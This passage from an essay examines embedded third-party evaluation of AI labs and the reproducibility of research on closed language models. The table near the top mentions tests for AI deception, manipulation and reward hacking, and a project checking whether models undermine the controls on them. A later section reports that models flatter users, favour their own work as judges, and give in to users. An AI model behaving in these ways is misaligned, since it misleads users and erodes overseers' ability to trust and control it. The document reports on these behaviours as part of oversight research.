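| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, and records of past training and evaluation runs | Limited access across training, evaluation and internal use |
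| Purpose | To assess Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices | To judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | To find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them |

Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, the company cannot veto METR's reports. According to the announcement, as quoted by Sizov, Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

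OpenAI lets its assessors publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement, under which Transluce controls what its report says. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may say whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the project will see all the findings.

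Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

All these projects concern safety. None was set up to find out why a model gets tribunal deadlines wrong, and a law office has no way to ask an embedded evaluator about it.

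### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An auditor with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

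The agreements include some safeguards for evaluators' independence. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the participating staff. There is also some evidence that an embedded evaluator can disagree with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

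The strongest part of Gyges's criticism is that a company can still end the arrangement despite these safeguards. A law can prevent that. Since August, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it where necessary, as the journalist Gao Ya (2026) explained in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office can order changes and impose fines if a company does not comply. Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the office if they find the model's technical documentation inadequate. A complaint could get them better documentation, but not a diagnosis of a particular error.

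Companies can object, with reason, that every additional insider could leak trade secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, thieves stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's servers and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information got out, but calls both incidents near-misses. OpenAI's solution is to have Transluce's staff work on site with OpenAI's devices. This makes a leak less likely, but evaluators then depend on the company for their equipment as well as their data.

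### A finding that only insiders can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that a confidential arrangement can keep informative evidence out of the public record. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described in October. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

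METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they still can't judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This matters more because much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read the same documents differently.

An explanation of a wrong answer would have the same problem. Suppose an embedded evaluator traces the wrong year for the bridge to a web page, and confirms this by having the company correct the page and repeat part of the training. The company then redacts the page, the training details and the results, so readers of the published report learn only that a faulty document caused the error.

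Outsiders can ask the original model about the bridge and get 1931 again, but that reproduces only the error. To reproduce the finding, they would need the training data, the training code and the intermediate versions of the model, so only a second team with similar access could repeat the work. For checking such findings, a company might do better to admit two independent teams than to give one team more access.

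Evaluators can also publish a prediction that outsiders can test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about METR's access in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), saying that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Suppose the faulty page also gives wrong years for three other bridges. The evaluator might be allowed to publish those bridges and years without identifying the page. If a model that had never seen the page had a one-in-50 chance of giving each wrong year, it would give all three once in 125,000 attempts. Anyone with an API account could ask the three questions, and three matching answers would be strong evidence that the model had learned from that page or a copy of it.

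## Which conclusions closed models can support

Very few researchers will ever get the access that METR has at Anthropic. The rest have only an API key or a chat window and must decide what they can conclude from the model's answers. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues concluded that using a closed model is a problem for most scientific purposes. They knew of no earlier analysis of when it is a problem. Many researchers still use closed models, and some of their reasons are good.

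### Versions, credit and missing information

The argument of Michaelov and colleagues concerns research that aims to say something about how a model will behave later, even if only on the next run. It goes roughly like this:

1. Past answers are evidence about a model only if its name still refers to the same system. Companies change closed models, sometimes without notice.
2. To credit behaviour to a language model, a researcher has to separate the model from the system prompt, filters and tools around it. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model.
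3. Many questions require the probabilities of particular words or a view of the model's internal states. Closed models return little besides text.
4. So closed models, as companies now offer them, do not generally support reliable conclusions about how well a model performs, how it compares with others or why it behaves as it does.

The table gives their verdict for each goal. An existence proof shows that some system can do a task, or behaves in a certain way, at least once.

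| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only if versions were stable | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only if researchers could also separate the model from the rest of the system | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from inputs and outputs | Only if the company also supplied the missing information | Yes |
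| Explaining internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

The complaint about versions has the most evidence. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, checked 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used at least one version that the company has since deprecated (marked for retirement), and 34.3% used at least one that the company has shut down. Only 1,348 papers, or 6.6%, have lost all the models they used from these companies. The true figures are probably higher, because only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Dong and colleagues counted experiments that nobody can rerun, but did not examine whether the findings were false.

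An evaluator can repeat a test on a pinned version of a model and monitor that version for changes, as Chauvin and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Finding no changes is evidence that the version is stable, so Michaelov and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that findings "only reliably apply to the specific executions" that the researcher ran. This evidence still falls short of the guarantee they want. They would like companies to let users choose an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period and assure users that it stays the same, and they know of no company that does all this.

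Whether a researcher has to separate the model from the system depends on the claim, as with the "pure" and "practical" scores for Claude Fable 5. Michaelov and colleagues accept that if versions were stable, researchers could evaluate and compare closed models as complete products, but not explain the differences. They are stricter about comparisons in their table because it covers the language models inside the products.

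The column for open-weight models is slightly too favorable. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that researchers without powerful computers use low-cost hosting services for these models, which they say resolve the versioning problem. But some of the hosted Llama endpoints that Gao and colleagues tested did not match Meta's weights, and most of Sarkar's models disappeared within weeks. Open weights solve the problem for people who run their own copy. Even then, as Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge, hidden training data can distort the results.

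### Closed models as baselines

A baseline is an existing system that researchers compare a new one with. In 2023, the language-processing researcher Anna Rogers argued against using closed models as baselines in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. Willison's post of the same name quotes her central claim that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" and should not become the kind of universal baseline that Google's open model BERT once was. Rogers proposed a rule: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

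The rule is easier to defend than the claim that nobody can meaningfully study closed models. Under the rule, authors may still test GPT-4, but reviewers can't insist on it. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the field's main conferences, also advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines, according to Michaelov and colleagues. The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers is a counterexample to the claim, because both teams learned a good deal about how GPT-4 had changed with only API access.

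Michaelov and colleagues are less strict than Rogers. They allow a closed model as an upper baseline to indicate what is achievable, much as researchers have used Google Translate. If an open translation model scores 70 and a closed product scores 85, then 85 is possible on that test. That score may go out of date. It may also partly reflect test sentences in the training data, so it doesn't prove that a system can translate that well.

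In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment for *Nature Reviews Psychology*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) argue that closed models threaten the transparency and reproducibility of psychological research. They recommend prioritising open models and standardising how researchers report their use of models.

Researchers still use closed models despite these problems. Dong and colleagues found that 47.8% of the papers published since 2023 used a model from one of the three main companies.

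### Why researchers use them anyway

The simplest reason to study closed models is that they are the ones people use. A psychologist who wants to know whether talking to ChatGPT changes people's political opinions would learn little from a model that hardly anyone talks to. Michaelov and colleagues agree, and exempt research on how deployed systems affect people, including research on harm. But this reason applies only to tests that resemble real use, and a bare API request may be no closer to what customers see than an open-weight model is.

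Some abilities also appear in closed models first. Dong and colleagues point out that in a paper about a newly released system, the newest model is the object of study, not a design choice. Michaelov and colleagues reply that readers should not take claims about a closed model's superior performance at face value, and that reported performance alone is no reason to choose one. This is a good reply to someone who wants to rank models, but a poor one to someone studying an ability that no open model has, because even a perfectly reproducible study of a model that fails at a task doesn't explain how another model succeeds.

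If people can check a closed model's solution, they don't need to reproduce the output. If a model factors 8,633 into 89 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it, even after the company retires the model. Michaelov and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), a study of how software engineering researchers use language models, similarly argues that differences between versions may matter little to the findings if a model only sorts data into categories and researchers validate its labels against a reliable reference. However, a correct solution doesn't show how good the model is at finding one. A team might have asked for a proof a thousand times and published the only one that worked.

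Cost matters too. Dong and colleagues found that richer countries use open-weight models more. A country whose share of use was ten percentage points higher tended to have a GDP per person 20–33% higher, depending on the year. The link between wealth and use was weakest for closed models, perhaps because using them doesn't require expensive hardware. Michaelov and colleagues argue that convenience can't make an unreliable inference reliable. They are right, but a journal that accepted only open-weight studies would probably exclude more work from poorer countries.

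One defence of research on closed models is that science rarely depends on exact reruns. If the same result appears in many models, losing access to one of them matters little.

### Fifty findings on twenty newer models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, put this to the test. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated each one on a panel of 20 models from eight developers, both open and closed, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line through the results by release date and calculated how much of the original effect was left:

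$$e = \frac{\text{fitted effect on 30 September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

A finding counts as expired if $e$ is 0.2 or less. In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were fake. If the effect is measured as that percentage, the finding expires when the trend line falls to 11%. A problem can remain serious after the finding expires. One fake citation in ten would still ruin a literature review, and some models may do much worse than the trend.

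By this measure, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had grown stronger. Many of the expired findings were failures at well-defined tasks, such as counting letters or finding a fact in the middle of a long text. Another, that models prefer abstracts written by AI, expired because the trend now points the other way. The three that grew stronger were models' preference for their own work when they act as judges, their tendency to praise what the user likes, and their failure to pick random numbers evenly.

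It is harder to say how long a finding lasts. Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that the expired effects had lasted about 16 months on average. This average excludes findings that still hold, so it understates how long a typical finding lasts. About 60% of the findings were still visible two years after publication.

Queen and Zou needed the original prompts and scoring method, but not the original model. If GPT-3.5 had still been available, sending it the same prompts would probably have produced about 55% fake citations again. That would have confirmed the original paper but provided no evidence about the models of 2026.

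A retest on a new model can't fully replace a rerun on the old one, however. If the new model doesn't show an effect, the models may have improved or the original finding may have been wrong, and researchers need the old model or something close to it to determine which.

Memorisation may also explain some of the expired findings. AI companies notice famous failures, and the prompts that revealed them have been public for years. A model that gives the right letter count for "strawberry" may have memorised the answer.

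The exact wording of a finding also matters. Queen and Zou list as expired the finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged. In Huang and Zhang's tests, also from 2026, GPT-5 mini often gave in on moral questions when a user stated the opposite opinion. The two results don't conflict, because moral questions have no agreed correct answers. But "expired" here doesn't mean that models no longer give in to users.

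Nor do twenty models amount to twenty independent tests. Developers train on similar text and copy each other's methods, so their models tend to share faults. If the results of $n$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry as much information about models in general as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. A panel from many developers is still much better than the usual practice. Dong and colleagues found OpenAI models in 95% of the papers that used a closed model, so much of what researchers have written about "language models" is really about one company's products.

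### Old results in the present tense

Many findings are out of date when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) looked at 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the median tested model was 474 days old when the study went online. In 2024, the median age was 226 days for preprints, which authors post before peer review, and 504 days for journal articles. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, therefore advises researchers to post preprints.

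Speed would help only so much, because the larger problem is often how claims are worded. Turner cites an April 2026 article in *PLOS One*, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain kinds of exam question. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner does not object to the design, and the article acknowledges the limitation, but its headline claim is about generative AI in general.

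*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) uses the term "claim currency" for how well a conclusion still holds after the models and surrounding systems change. A ranking of models can become outdated with the next release, while a finding about whether students trust chatbots may last for years. Queen and Zou's results are only loosely consistent with this. Three of their ten findings about models as judges and reviewers persisted or grew stronger, compared with 11 of 50 overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

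### What authors should report

Dong and colleagues propose that anyone who uses a hosted model report four things:

- the provider, the endpoint, and whether the model had memory, search or other tools;
- whether the company still serves that version, and any retirement date it has announced;
- what others can do after retirement, such as use saved outputs or a named open-weight substitute with its own score, or else a plain statement that exact replication will be impossible;
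- the number of calls and tokens, and roughly what they cost.

These are in addition to the exact version of the model. Saved outputs are probably the most valuable item. Sarkar writes that half of the study of prompt structure would have been unfalsifiable if only the summary tables had survived. Behavioural scientists now have their own consensus checklist, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026).

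There is less agreement on how reviewers should use this information. Michaelov and colleagues consider it valid to reject a paper that neither justifies its use of a closed model nor limits its conclusions accordingly. Dong and colleagues want their items to be reporting requirements, not grounds for rejection, and worry that reviewers could penalize poorer institutions for their small budgets. Both positions can be accommodated if reviewers reject papers for claiming too much, but never merely because a company has retired the model.

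### Four claims

The easiest kind of claim to support is that a product gave a particular harmful answer at a particular time, because one genuine record proves it. The report should include the whole conversation, the date, the product and its settings, whether the product could draw on earlier chats, and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a harmful answer on the first try suggests a very different risk from one on the five-thousandth, even though either would prove the claim.

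The record must also come from the product named in the claim. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported false answers from chatbots, Google objected that the tests had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so it doesn't show what the website would have answered earlier. But the objection is fair if a claim about the website rests on evidence from an API. An open-weight baseline can only show whether other models give the same answer, not whether the product gave it.

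The claim that model A reasons better than model B needs far more evidence. The evaluator should report exact versions, dates, the harness, the reasoning effort, any fallbacks and the result for each question, and should test both models over the same period. This would support the claim that A's service outperformed B's on those tasks at that time. Attributing the difference to the language model also requires excluding the effects of the filters and tools. Attributing it to the model's reasoning requires evidence that the model did not recall the answers, and a test that measures reasoning. Whether a test measures what it is meant to measure is known as construct validity, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among three hard problems in evaluating language models, alongside contamination and sensitivity to prompts.

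An open-weight baseline helps if the models were tested at different times. Suppose model B scored 80% in May and model A scored 85% in November. The evaluator also ran an open-weight model on the same computer both times, and its score rose from 60% to 66%. If that rise is too large to be chance, the harness or the grader has probably changed, since the weights have not, and A's five-point lead is no evidence that A is better.

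"Language models invent references" was a reasonable summary in 2023 but is misleading now. The statement would stay true if it named the model and the year and used the past tense. To support a general claim, researchers should test models from several developers, of different sizes and ages, and publish the prompts and marking rules so that others can repeat the test on later models. An open-weight baseline is most useful for these repeat tests. If a later team gets the original result from the same open-weight copy, its method probably matches the first team's, so a different result from newer models probably reflects a difference in the models.

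An evaluator testing a closed model can report every change to the input, including those that made no difference, and conclude that the model answers as if a 30-day limit applied to all appeals. The evaluator can't conclude that the model got the deadline wrong because its training taught it a false rule, which is a claim about mechanism. An open-weight model that makes the same mistake can suggest further questions for the closed one, but finding a mechanism in the open-weight model doesn't show that the closed model shares it.
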